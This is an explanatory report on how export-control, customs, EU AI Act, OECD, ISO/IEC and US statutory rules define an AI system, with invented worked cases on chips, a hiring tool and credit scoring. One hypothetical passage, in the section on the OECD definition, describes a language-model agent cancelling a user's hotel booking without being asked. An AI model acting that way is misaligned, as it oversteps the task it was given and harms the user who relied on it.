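# How legal and trade rules decide what counts as an AI system

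## Why must a law decide what counts as AI, and how can it?

Artificial intelligence has no single legal definition. Governments write rules about it for different purposes, including keeping fast chips away from a rival, collecting tariffs, protecting people who are judged by software, and buying software with public money. Each rule needs a test to determine what it covers. The test decides whether an exporter must get a licence, whether an importer owes duty, and whether a software company has to file documents about its product or, sometimes, stop selling it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies only to systems that meet the definition in its Article 3(1), as the European Commission notes in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The same limit applies to the Act's outright bans, which took effect together with the definition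 on 2 February 2025.

The same product can count as AI under one rule and not under another. The European Commission gives an email spam filter as an example of an AI system under the EU AI Act, but exporting one doesn't require a US licence for AI hardware. Shipping an advanced AI chip to China does require a US licence, but a bare chip without software doesn't produce predictions or recommendations, so it is hard to see how it could be an AI system under the Act.

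### Training, weights and FLOP

Several of the tests depend on how engineers make an AI model. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers. For the spam filter, people label a set of emails as spam or not spam. A computer runs each email through the function, compares the result with the label, and adjusts the weights to make the next guess slightly better. It goes through the whole set many times. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, learn in much the same way, except that nobody has to write the labels. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the computer compares that prediction with the fragment that actually comes next.

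When training ends, the weights are stored in a file. To run the model, someone loads that file onto a computer and gives it new input, such as an email. Answering one request takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took. A copy of the file works as well as the original, and whoever holds a copy can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish the file for anyone to download (an open-weight model), and others keep it private (a closed-weight model).

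Engineers count the work of training in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total for the whole job, which people write as a power of ten: 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second, which is the right order of magnitude for a modern AI chip, would need more than 3,000 years to get there. Ten thousand such chips running flat out would need about 116 days. (Confusingly, FLOPS or FLOP/s means operations *per second*, a speed and not a total. Rules about chips tend to use speeds, and rules about models use totals.)

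### From chip to company

In an invented case, a cloud company in Texas imports a rack of AI servers that holds 72 advanced chips. It uses the rack to train a model for a customer, the American subsidiary of a software firm in Dublin. The subsidiary copies the model's weights to Dublin, the parent builds them into a hiring tool, and a retailer in Spain uses the tool to screen job applicants. A legislator who wanted to regulate "the AI" in this case would have at least eight possible targets.

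Rules can apply to AI at several levels, and the smallest is the chip. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civil and military uses, give each item on their control list an export control classification number (ECCN). Advanced chips fall under 3A090, largely because of their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of speed. Servers and other computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Customs officers also deal with servers, but they classify them under a tariff code by type of machine, regardless of what they will compute.

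A rule can apply to a data centre if it houses enough servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the EAR, issued such a rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. As the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Linked data centres count together, so operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between sites that they network into one pool.

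Once training is over, the model is stored in a file of weights and would survive the loss of the Texas rack. BIS tried to control such files directly through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which put the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models on the control list under the new number 4E091. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule deleted the entry.

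The hiring tool in Dublin combines a model's weights with a screen, a store of applications, and code that turns the model's output into a ranking. This finished whole is roughly what the AI Act means by an AI system. The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and go into many different systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law classifies systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by risk, and the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on models later, during negotiations.

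The Spanish retailer may never receive any of this. It can use the tool in a browser while the weights and the chips stay where they are, and a foreign company could likewise rent the Texas rack by the hour. In both cases the customer gets a service over a network and no object crosses a border. Renting is what the November 2026 rule is about: the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said it wanted to stop companies from getting around the limits on shipments by computing in third countries. (The announcement speaks of "super intelligence" chips. That label has no bearing on who needs a licence, which still depends on ECCNs and TPP.)

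A rule can also apply to a particular use of AI. The model in the example could summarise meeting notes or rank applicants, but only the ranking could affect anyone's job prospects. The European Commission's *Employment* page justifies singling out recruitment on the grounds that AI systems may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

A rule can also apply to a company regardless of where its equipment is. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that its licence requirement for advanced computing items covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). If the software firm had its head office in Shanghai and only a branch in Dublin, the branch could not receive a rack like the Texan one without a licence.

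Some of these eight places are easier to police than others. Officials can count chips and servers because they are physical objects that somebody has to make, sell and ship, but they can learn little about what a chip will do by inspecting it in transit. An applicant is harmed when the system is used, and customs officers can't inspect that use.

### Five ways to draw the line

After choosing a layer, a law must still specify which chips, models or uses it covers. Most rules are to some degree both *over-inclusive*, covering things that their purpose does not require, and *under-inclusive*, missing things that it does require.

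**A functional description** states what a system does. Article 3(1) of the AI Act uses one, centred on the requirement that the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Such a description can outlast any particular technology, but it leads to argument over borderline cases, and the Commission itself warns against applying the definition mechanically. Even where the definition is clear, it can treat two systems with the same effects differently. Suppose the Spanish retailer replaces its hiring tool with a scoring formula that a manager writes by hand, with set points for a degree and for each year of experience. The formula might turn away exactly the same applicants, but the Act would not cover it, because the preamble excludes systems that follow rules defined only by people.

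**A list of techniques** defines AI by the methods engineers use to build it. The preamble to the AI Act includes a short list to help explain the functional description. It names machine learning, where a system learns from data, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, where a system reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded. An engineer can usually tell at once whether a product uses a listed technique. But a law that relied only on a list would need an update whenever a new method appeared, and it would treat a trivial program and a dangerous one alike if both used the same method.

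**A numerical threshold** depends on a measurement. BIS used one for model weights. The 2025 framework required a licence to export closed weights anywhere in the world if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and BIS would start from a presumption of refusal, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The law firm Jenner & Block, in *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, calls the threshold a proxy for a model's capabilities. A proxy is a measurable feature that a rule uses in place of the capability or risk it is meant to address, generally because that capability or risk is harder to measure or prove.

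The proxy would not have caught the invented case. If each of the 72 chips did 10^15 operations a second without a pause for 90 days, the total would be about 5.6 × 10^23, or roughly 1/180 of the threshold, so the weights could have gone to Dublin without a licence under that entry. Whether the threshold is under-inclusive depends on the rule's purpose. It probably isn't for a rule meant to keep the most powerful models from military rivals, since a model that one rack can train in three months is not one of the most powerful. It would be a terrible threshold for a rule meant to protect job applicants.

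The framework also exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block explain, so it could require a licence for one model but not for another that was equally capable. If capability is the concern, the framework seems to cover too little, although requiring a licence for a file that anyone can already download would not have achieved much.

**A list of uses** classifies a system by what people do with it, regardless of the model's size. Annex III of the AI Act is such a list, and it includes recruitment. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* makes the systems on that list high-risk. The resulting duties start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. Lists of uses tend to cover too much, because plenty of harmless software is used near sensitive decisions. For example, a program that only converts CVs into a common format is still part of recruitment.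 Article 6 therefore exempts a system if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task. The exemption does not apply to any system that profiles people.

**An order naming specific products** doesn't need a general test for AI. On 12 June 2026 the US government directed the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The order was therefore over-inclusive in practice, even though it named only two models. Anthropic also argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the government. If so, the order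 was also under-inclusive, but this is difficult to judge because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

### Who classifies, and who can overrule them

In most of these schemes, the company classifies its own product first. An exporter checks its chip against the control list, and an importer declares a customs code for its goods. Under the AI Act, the provider, broadly the firm that develops a system and markets it under its own name, decides whether the system is high-risk. The company knows the product best, but it also gains from a lenient classification, so officials can challenge its decision. Customs can assign a different code and charge the importer the difference in duty, and BIS can penalise an exporter who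 ships an item without a required licence.

Suppose the Dublin firm believes its hiring tool qualifies for one of the exceptions in Article 6 of the AI Act. It must write down its assessment and register the tool in an EU database before selling it. The amendment published by the Council of the European Union (2026) shortens the registration form but keeps both duties. Under *Article 80* (European Commission), a national market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the assessment carries out its own evaluation. If the authority finds the tool high-risk, it orders the firm to bring the tool into line with the rules by a deadline. The firm faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the tool to avoid the rules.

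The Dublin firm would probably lose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include the example of a system that ranks candidates to help an employment agency's caseworkers. They conclude that the exceptions do not cover this system, because the ranking directly affects who gets referred to an employer. Article 6 required the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish the draft until 19 May. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority.

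US officials have reversed the starting point for certain advanced logic chips. BIS presumes that these chips fall under 3A090 and are meant for data centres. A factory that makes such a chip for a designer without BIS approval must overcome that presumption before it can treat the chip as anything else. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways of doing so.

The government can also classify a system and tell only the company concerned. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) suggests that the June order most likely rested on a power to "inform" a firm privately that it needs a licence for activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but the breadth of the June order was unprecedented. It shut out every foreign national in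 the world from two models that had never been under any export control. Later in the year the administration drew up a framework for AI models but did not publish it, so a developer without a copy has no way to classify its own model. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers and who has access to the text.

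## What do standards bodies and general statutes mean by an AI system?

Unlike the US framework, most official definitions of AI are published, and several follow a single text. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted that text on 22 May 2019 in its AI Principles. The Principles are recommendations to governments and do not bind companies. But the OECD argues that governments need a definition before they can legislate, and that a shared one would help their rules fit together across borders.

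The 2019 wording defined an AI system as a machine-based system that worked towards objectives set by people and made predictions, recommendations or decisions that influenced its surroundings. The US Congress used almost the same words in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. They are now in the U.S. Code, at paragraph 3 of *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, where a second sentence describes how such systems work.

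The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published their own definition of an AI system in July 2022, in a vocabulary of AI terms called ISO/IEC 22989. Many countries have reissued the vocabulary, including Slovenia in SIST's *Information technology* (2026).

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, used the revised definition almost word for word in its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. As a treaty, the convention binds the states that ratify it, and they must implement its principles through their own measures.

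| | OECD 2019 | US § 9401(3) | ISO/IEC 22989 | OECD 2023 | Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | machine-based system | machine-based system | engineered system | machine-based system | machine-based system |
| Objectives | human-defined | human-defined | human-defined | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit |
| What it does | makes outputs | makes outputs; second sentence adds perception, modelling and inference | generates outputs | infers from its input how to generate outputs | infers from its input how to generate outputs |
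| Outputs | predictions, recommendations or decisions | predictions, recommendations or decisions | "such as" content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions | "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| Surroundings | influences real or virtual environments | influences real or virtual environments | no condition | can influence physical or virtual environments | may influence physical or virtual environments |

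Some of the OECD's 2023 changes tidy the wording. The OECD replaced "real" with "physical" because the old contrast with "virtual" implied that virtual environments were not real. It also reworded the sentence on how AI systems vary in autonomy, adding that they vary in "adaptiveness after deployment". Some systems, such as voice recognition that adjusts to its user, keep changing once they are in use. The definition does not require this, so a model that never changes after release still counts as an AI system.

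The changes to the objectives, the verb and the outputs matter more. Their effect is easiest to see on products.

### Five products under each wording

The verdicts below are based only on the wording of the definitions. A court or regulator would also consider the law's purpose, and could well decide differently.

| | OECD 2019 | US § 9401(3) | ISO/IEC 22989 | OECD 2023 and Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
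| Simple thermostat | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Spreadsheet formula that adds up a column | No | No | Arguably yes | Probably not |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spam filter trained on labelled email | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Yes, with some room for argument | Yes, with some room for argument | Yes, with some room for argument | Yes |

Dropping "human-defined" from the OECD's definition matters mainly for agents. A language-model agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop and gives it tools, so that it can search the web, run code or send email until it has finished a task. A user who asks an agent to book a flight has defined an objective, but the model also has tendencies that nobody wrote down. The OECD gives the example of ChatGPT, whose objectives come partly from imitating human text and partly from reinforcement learning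 from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated highly.

Suppose the agent cancels the user's existing hotel booking, unasked, because the new flight lands a day later. Its owner could argue that the agent was not acting as an "AI system" at the time, because nobody had defined that objective. This argument is weak, since the agent was still working on a task that a person gave it. The 2023 wording makes the definition slightly wider and is mainly useful for ruling out this argument, which the American statute and the ISO/IEC standard leave available.

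(ISO/IEC 22989 has a separate entry for an "AI agent", an automated entity that senses its environment and acts "to achieve its goals". The word "its" avoids the question of who set the goals. Read literally, the entry also seems to fit a thermostat.)

**Adding "infers"** is the only change that could exclude products from the definition. A thermostat fits the 2019 text fairly easily, because somebody sets the objective at 21 degrees, and the device compares a reading with that number and decides to switch on a boiler that warms a real room. Most people would say that a definition of AI shouldn't cover a thermostat.

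The OECD's explanation of "infers" leaves it fairly unclear whether the word fixes the problem. The OECD says a system infers when it computes an output by passing its input through "one or more models and underlying algorithms". Its example is a neural network, a kind of model loosely inspired by the brain, that takes in the pixels of an image and identifies what the picture shows. The thermostat probably falls outside the definition because it has nothing one would normally call a model, but a lawyer could argue that "below 21, switch on" is a very small model. The OECD adds to the uncertainty by counting rules among the possible inputs and by presenting the new verb as a way to stress the importance of input rather than to exclude systems.

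The OECD (2024) followed with an explanatory memorandum dated 5 March 2024. It broadens "infers" further by applying the word to the building of a system, when engineers derive a model from data, as well as to the finished model's production of answers. However, the memorandum's stated aim is to explain what counts as an AI system for the purposes of the OECD's own recommendation, and it was not drafted to decide who should be fined. The EU AI Act uses the same verb in a narrower sense that does exclude some software.

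Congress reached a similar result with different wording. According to the second sentence of section 9401(3), AI systems perceive environments, abstract those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and use "model inference" to formulate options for information or action. The thermostat perceives its environment but does not abstract its perceptions into models. Whether that disqualifies the thermostat is less clear, because the sentence describes AI systems without stating that a machine that works differently is not one. A court that treated the sentence as only an illustration would be left with the 2019 wording, which covers the thermostat.

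A learning thermostat, which works out a household's routine from weeks of readings, is AI under all five texts, even though it may look exactly like the simple one.

A traditional chess engine contains no machine learning, yet it "infers" in the OECD's sense. It looks ahead through millions of possible positions, scores each with a formula that programmers wrote by hand, and picks the move that leads to the best score. People wrote every rule in it, but the engine computes the move from a model of the game, which is enough to count as inference. The word can therefore cover systems that follow human instructions as well as systems that learn. At most, it excludes systems whose answers somebody fixed beforehand, and the difference between computing an answer and having it fixed beforehand is one of degree.

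**The list of outputs** changed in two ways, and the less noticed change, from a closed list to an open one, may matter more. Under the 2019 text, a system had to make predictions, recommendations or decisions. The 2023 text and ISO/IEC 22989 both put "such as" before their lists, so other outputs can count too. A spreadsheet formula that adds up a column of invoices produces none of the three outputs on the 2019 list. But a spreadsheet is an engineered system, and the formula produces an output for an objective that a person defined, so together they meet every requirement of the ISO/IEC definition.

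A note under that definition mentions techniques related to artificial intelligence, but only as something the system "can use", so it doesn't narrow the definition. The reference is also circular, because the standard defines artificial intelligence as the discipline of researching and developing AI systems. This is tolerable in a vocabulary, since engineers mostly know what the term means, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty.

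If a manager forecasts sales with a spreadsheet formula that adds 5% to last year's figure, then orders stock to match, the 2019 wording covers the spreadsheet because its prediction influences the real world. The 2023 wording probably doesn't, because the manager did the inferring. But most spreadsheet programs also have a function that fits a straight line through past figures and extends it. The computer then derives two numbers, a slope and a starting point, from data, which is what training does with billions of weights. The OECD's definition sets no minimum size or difficulty, so on its face it includes the fitted line, a method statisticians have used since the early nineteenth century.

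The OECD also added the word "content" to make clear that the Principles apply to generative AI, which produces text, images or video. It said the addition was technically unnecessary because content is a subset of the outputs already listed. A chatbot's essay can be called a prediction, since it is a string of predicted text fragments, but few judges would find that the natural way to describe it. A lawyer who relies on section 9401(3), which does not mention content, still has to make that argument. ISO and IEC had "content" in their definition in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

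The spam filter clearly fits all of these definitions. People define its objective, training abstracts their labelled emails into a model, and the filter decides where each new message goes. A filter that blocks only the addresses its owner has typed in is closer to the simple thermostat.

### How a voluntary standard acquires legal force

Nobody has to follow an ISO/IEC standard merely because it exists, but countries adopt many such standards. The European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard on 26 June 2023 without changing it. CEN's rules obliged the standards organisations of 34 countries to make it a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it, though following the standard is still voluntary. The edition that SIST, the Slovenian standards institute, issued in July 2026 is an English text with international, European and Slovenian covers.

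A European standard needs a further step to gain legal effect. The AI Act states many duties broadly. For instance, a high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and people must be able to oversee it. The European Commission asks CEN and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, to work out in detail how a company can meet such duties. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes drafts, and national standards bodies comment and vote on them. If the Commission is satisfied with the final text, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a *harmonised standard*, and under Article 40 of the Act, if a provider follows it, its product is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

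If the Dublin firm with the hiring tool follows the standard, that presumption means an authority that objects has to explain what is still wrong. The firm may use its own methods instead, but it would then have to demonstrate from scratch that they are good enough. The Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though private bodies write it. In 2024 the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards, which those bodies normally sell.

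ISO/IEC 22989 alone cannot be used to show that a product complies with the Act, because it is a vocabulary and contains no requirements for a product to meet. It can enter the law indirectly if a harmonised standard uses its terms. But no standard can widen the Act's definition of an AI system, so a spreadsheet that falls outside that definition stays outside even if it would count as AI under ISO/IEC 22989.

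The Commission originally wanted the European standards for the AI Act by April 2025, but JTC 21 missed that date. The first of the drafts, on quality management, reached public enquiry only in October 2025. The shortage of finished standards was one reason EU legislators later postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027.

The vocabulary also lags behind the technology. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), an entry in the German standards catalogue, records that an amendment adding terms for generative AI has been in progress since May 2024. The public enquiry on the European version closed in November 2025. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) gives a publication date of 17 March 2027, which would be more than four years after ChatGPT's release. Another DIN entry records that work on a second amendment began in October 2025.

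A legislature can also write a standard directly into a statute. Texas did this in its 2025 AI law, which gives companies a defence if they find a violation through their own review and substantially follow a recognised risk management framework. World Trade Organization rules also require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

Companies can also adopt a definition by contract. Suppose the Spanish retailer's contract obliges the Dublin firm to disclose every "AI system as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" in its product. The firm has then agreed to the widest of the five definitions, and forgetting to disclose a scoring spreadsheet could put it in breach even if no public law would count that spreadsheet as AI.

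US presidents borrow definitions in the same way. An executive order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) defines "artificial intelligence" by citing section 9401(3) without repeating its text. Borrowing saves drafting and keeps documents consistent, but it also means that amending one paragraph of the US Code could change what many documents cover. For that reason, an order of September 2026 mattered for more than its wording.

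### Executive Order 14434 and "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump first promoted the name in a speech to the United Nations about a week before the order, arguing that people hear "artificial" as meaning fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. More than 50,000 voted, and 65% chose "super". The order mentions no other consultation. The copy that Trump posted also has the signatures of six technology executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

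The White House says the old name understates what the technology can do, because today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", according to passages quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). In the AI industry, the one-word "superintelligence" usually refers much more specifically to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities.

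The order defines Super Intelligence to cover whatever section 9401(3) already covers, which has nothing to do with either idea. Because that paragraph sets no level of capability, the term in federal documents includes email spam filters and, on the broadest reading, thermostats.

The renaming applies to letters, websites, reports, policy papers and other non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits. Existing regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and no product's legal duties changed on 29 September. In *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's analysis published the day after the signing, Dickey describes the practical problem as managing two vocabularies. Federal material will use "SI", while state laws, company policies and the questionnaires that firms send to their suppliers will still use "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in one setting but not in another.

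The two definitions could lead to different answers about the same product. If a supplier's contract uses the ISO/IEC definition of AI and a federal agency asks the supplier to list its "SI", the adding-up spreadsheet arguably counts as AI under the contract but does not belong on the agency's list. For now, a careful company can handle this by checking which definition each document uses. Federal purchasing has a further definition. The law firm Wiley expects the new term to appear in calls for bids and official guidance. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it also warns that federal terminology may diverge from international standards and from the compliance programmes companies have built on them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that develops voluntary AI standards, has already announced that it is updating its communications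 to include the new term.

Agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. Giella found a State Department page that introduces an initiative as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence but uses "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects listed under its Office of Science have "AI" in their descriptions. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep the term artificial intelligence whatever the federal government calls it, so a company that deals with both governments will need both terms.

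The order's instruction to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, could have more legal effect than any other part of it. It gave him 60 days to submit proposed legislation that would define Super Intelligence and might change the statutory definition of AI. Wiley expects the proposal to affect related statutes such as the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that funds chip manufacturing and research. If the new definition covered only the most capable models, Super Intelligence would have its own meaning, but it would no longer be tied to the definition of AI in section 9401(3), and the two terms would cover different systems.

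The 60 days ended on 28 November 2026. No draft appears to have become public by 6 December, when Giella still gave the section 9401(3) wording as the definition of Super Intelligence. Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since he had to submit a text but did not have to publish it. Only Congress could put a new definition into the statute, and at least one member is unenthusiastic. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, predicted in early December that from next year Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence, except for frontier language models that are near or at superintelligence.

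## Which software is an AI system under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act copies most of its definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), from the OECD's 2023 text, but attaches bans and fines to it. If a program doesn't meet the definition, its provider has no duties under the Act's rules on AI systems, even if the program decides who gets a loan. The European Commission's guidelines split the definition into seven elements, most of which exclude almost no software.

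| Element of Article 3(1) | How the Commission reads it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Any hardware and software that computes, including quantum and even biological computers | Work that people do without a machine |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Systems that people operate entirely by hand |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | The system can go on learning in use but need not | Nothing |
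| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that developers wrote, or that arise from training data or from use | Nothing |
| "infers" how to generate outputs | The system draws on machine learning or on encoded knowledge | Nearly everything that the Act leaves out |
| outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad categories | Very little |
| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Effects on objects, digital spaces, data flows or other software | Very little |

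The autonomy requirement is easy to meet. If a clerk types in an applicant's income and the program works out a score that nobody specified in advance, the program is autonomous enough for the Commission. A pocket calculator might also meet the requirement. The Commission also accepts that a system may have some elements of the Act's definition only while engineers are building it, or only while people are using it.

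### Recital 12 and the word "infers"

The remaining criterion is the capability to infer, which Recital 12, the part of the preamble explaining the definition, calls a "key characteristic" of AI systems. The recital distinguishes AI systems from simpler traditional software and excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". A recital is not binding by itself, as the law firm Orrick points out in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), but it guides how people interpret the article.

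Like the OECD's memorandum, recital 12 uses "infer" for both producing an output from an input and deriving a model from data. Nearly every program does the first in some sense, so the European Commission puts most weight on the second. In practice, whether software counts as an AI system therefore depends on how engineers built it. The recital lists machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as the two families of techniques that count.

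This works well for machine learning, where a computer sets the weights, but is awkward for systems that reason from encoded knowledge. The Commission's example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms using knowledge that engineers encoded from many doctors. The system counts as AI even though people wrote down all of that knowledge. It seems to differ from ordinary rule-following software because it combines its rules to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down for that particular patient. It is unclear how much combining is enough, and the Commission refers elsewhere in the same guidelines to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes those different.

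### The techniques annex of 2021

The Commission's first attempt was a definition by technique. Its 2021 proposal, whose wording appears in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), covered software that engineers had developed with a method listed in Annex I and that could generate outputs for objectives set by people. Annex I had three entries:

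- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (a way of updating probabilities as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods.

The last entry covered a great deal of ordinary office software. Minimize Regret's blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021) reproduced the list, concluded that it included everything, and welcomed that. This view has some merit. If the list is long enough, a bank can't avoid the law by switching to a simpler method, and a rejected applicant has the same protection whichever method the bank used.

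The objections were that the list swept in statistics nobody thinks of as AI, and that a fixed list ages.

Legislators narrowed the definition in steps. According to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, one draft covered only machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and named logistic regression, a common statistical method, as a kind of machine learning. The final Act replaced the annex of techniques with a description that names no technology. The European Commission's *Recital 12* explains that the definition should stay close to the work of international organisations and leave room for rapid technical change. The definition has accommodated such change fairly well. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes that the definition's breadth lets it take in generative tools, though some scholars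 still find it too broad.

Recital 12 keeps the first two entries from the old annex's list of techniques but omits the third, on statistics. The drafting history doesn't settle whether the Act covers logistic regression. A bank can argue that legislators meant to exclude statistical methods. Its opponents can answer that the intermediate draft already counted logistic regression as machine learning, so removing the statistics entry would not have excluded it.

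### The Commission's four exclusions

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on the definition, but a dispute over the same statistical method, logistic regression, delayed them. *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 5 February that Commission departments were arguing over whether the law should cover it. The European Commission (2025) released a first version of the guidelines the next day, four days after the definition took effect, and formally adopted them on 29 July 2025. They do not bind courts or national authorities.

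The adopted text describes four groups of software that the European Commission excludes from the definition because they can infer only narrowly or not at all.

The first group the Commission excludes is systems for mathematical optimisation. Its examples include weather models that use machine learning to approximate slow calculations about clouds or turbulence, and satellite systems that use it to predict network traffic so they can share out bandwidth. The Commission excludes these because the learning makes an established calculation faster and does not adjust how the system makes decisions. It also puts "linear or logistic regression methods" in this group, because it considers that they can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. It suggests that many years of established use are one sign that a system does only basic data processing. That would exclude the fitted line in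 a spreadsheet, which the OECD's wording covers.

Basic data processing means following fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling. Examples include a database query for everyone who bought a certain product last month and a standard spreadsheet without AI features. A dashboard that charts sales by region is also not an AI system under the Act, since it doesn't recommend how to sell more.

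Classical heuristics are rules of thumb for finding a good answer when an exact one would take too long. The Commission excludes them, giving the example of a traditional chess program without machine learning, which the OECD's explanation of "infers" would include. But the Commission's guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the logic-based techniques that count as AI, and looking ahead through chess moves is a search method. It is unclear how a developer of route-planning software, for example, should choose between the two passages.

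Simple prediction systems include those that forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, or a share price as its historical average. The Commission acknowledges that some of these technically use machine learning, but places them outside the definition "due to [their] performance", because a basic statistical rule could perform as well.

### Three credit-scoring tools

Suppose a bank in Lyon has three programs that estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan. It runs all three on an applicant whose debts equal 40% of a year's income and who has missed one payment.

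The bank's credit manager made **the points table**, using experience to assign points for debt and missed payments and writing down the risk each total represents. The applicant's total corresponds to an 11% risk.

**The logistic regression** uses the same facts in a formula. It first computes a number z, then turns z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

z = −4 + 3 × (debt ÷ income) + 0.7 × (missed payments)

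p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

For this applicant z is −4 + 1.2 + 0.7 = −2.1, so p is about 0.109, or 11%. The manager chose which facts to include. A computer found the numbers −4, 3 and 0.7 by searching for the values that best matched the outcomes of 50,000 old loans, each labelled as repaid or not.

**The boosted decision trees** learn from the same loans. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed more than one payment, with a score at the end of each path. The computer builds one small tree, then a second to correct the first one's errors, and continues for several hundred trees. The sum of their scores again gives 11%.

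The three programs would accept and reject nearly the same people. But the Act lists assessing creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so only those that are AI systems will face the high-risk duties from December 2027.

Like the Spanish retailer's hand-written formula, the points table falls outside the definition because people alone defined its rules. That exclusion would not apply if the manager had run a regression and rounded the results into points instead of choosing the points himself or herself. The table might look identical, but a computer would have derived its rules from data, and recital 12 excludes only rules defined solely by people.

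The boosted trees count as an AI system because a computer derived several hundred trees from labelled examples. The Commission calls this supervised learning, and its examples include fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. The bank's lawyers might argue that the exclusion for simple prediction applies. If the regression does as well as the trees, and regression is a "basic statistical learning rule", then the Commission's sentence, read literally, excludes the trees too. The Commission can't have meant that, because its examples of simple prediction are mostly plain averages, but its wording does make a program's legal status depend on how well another program would have performed.

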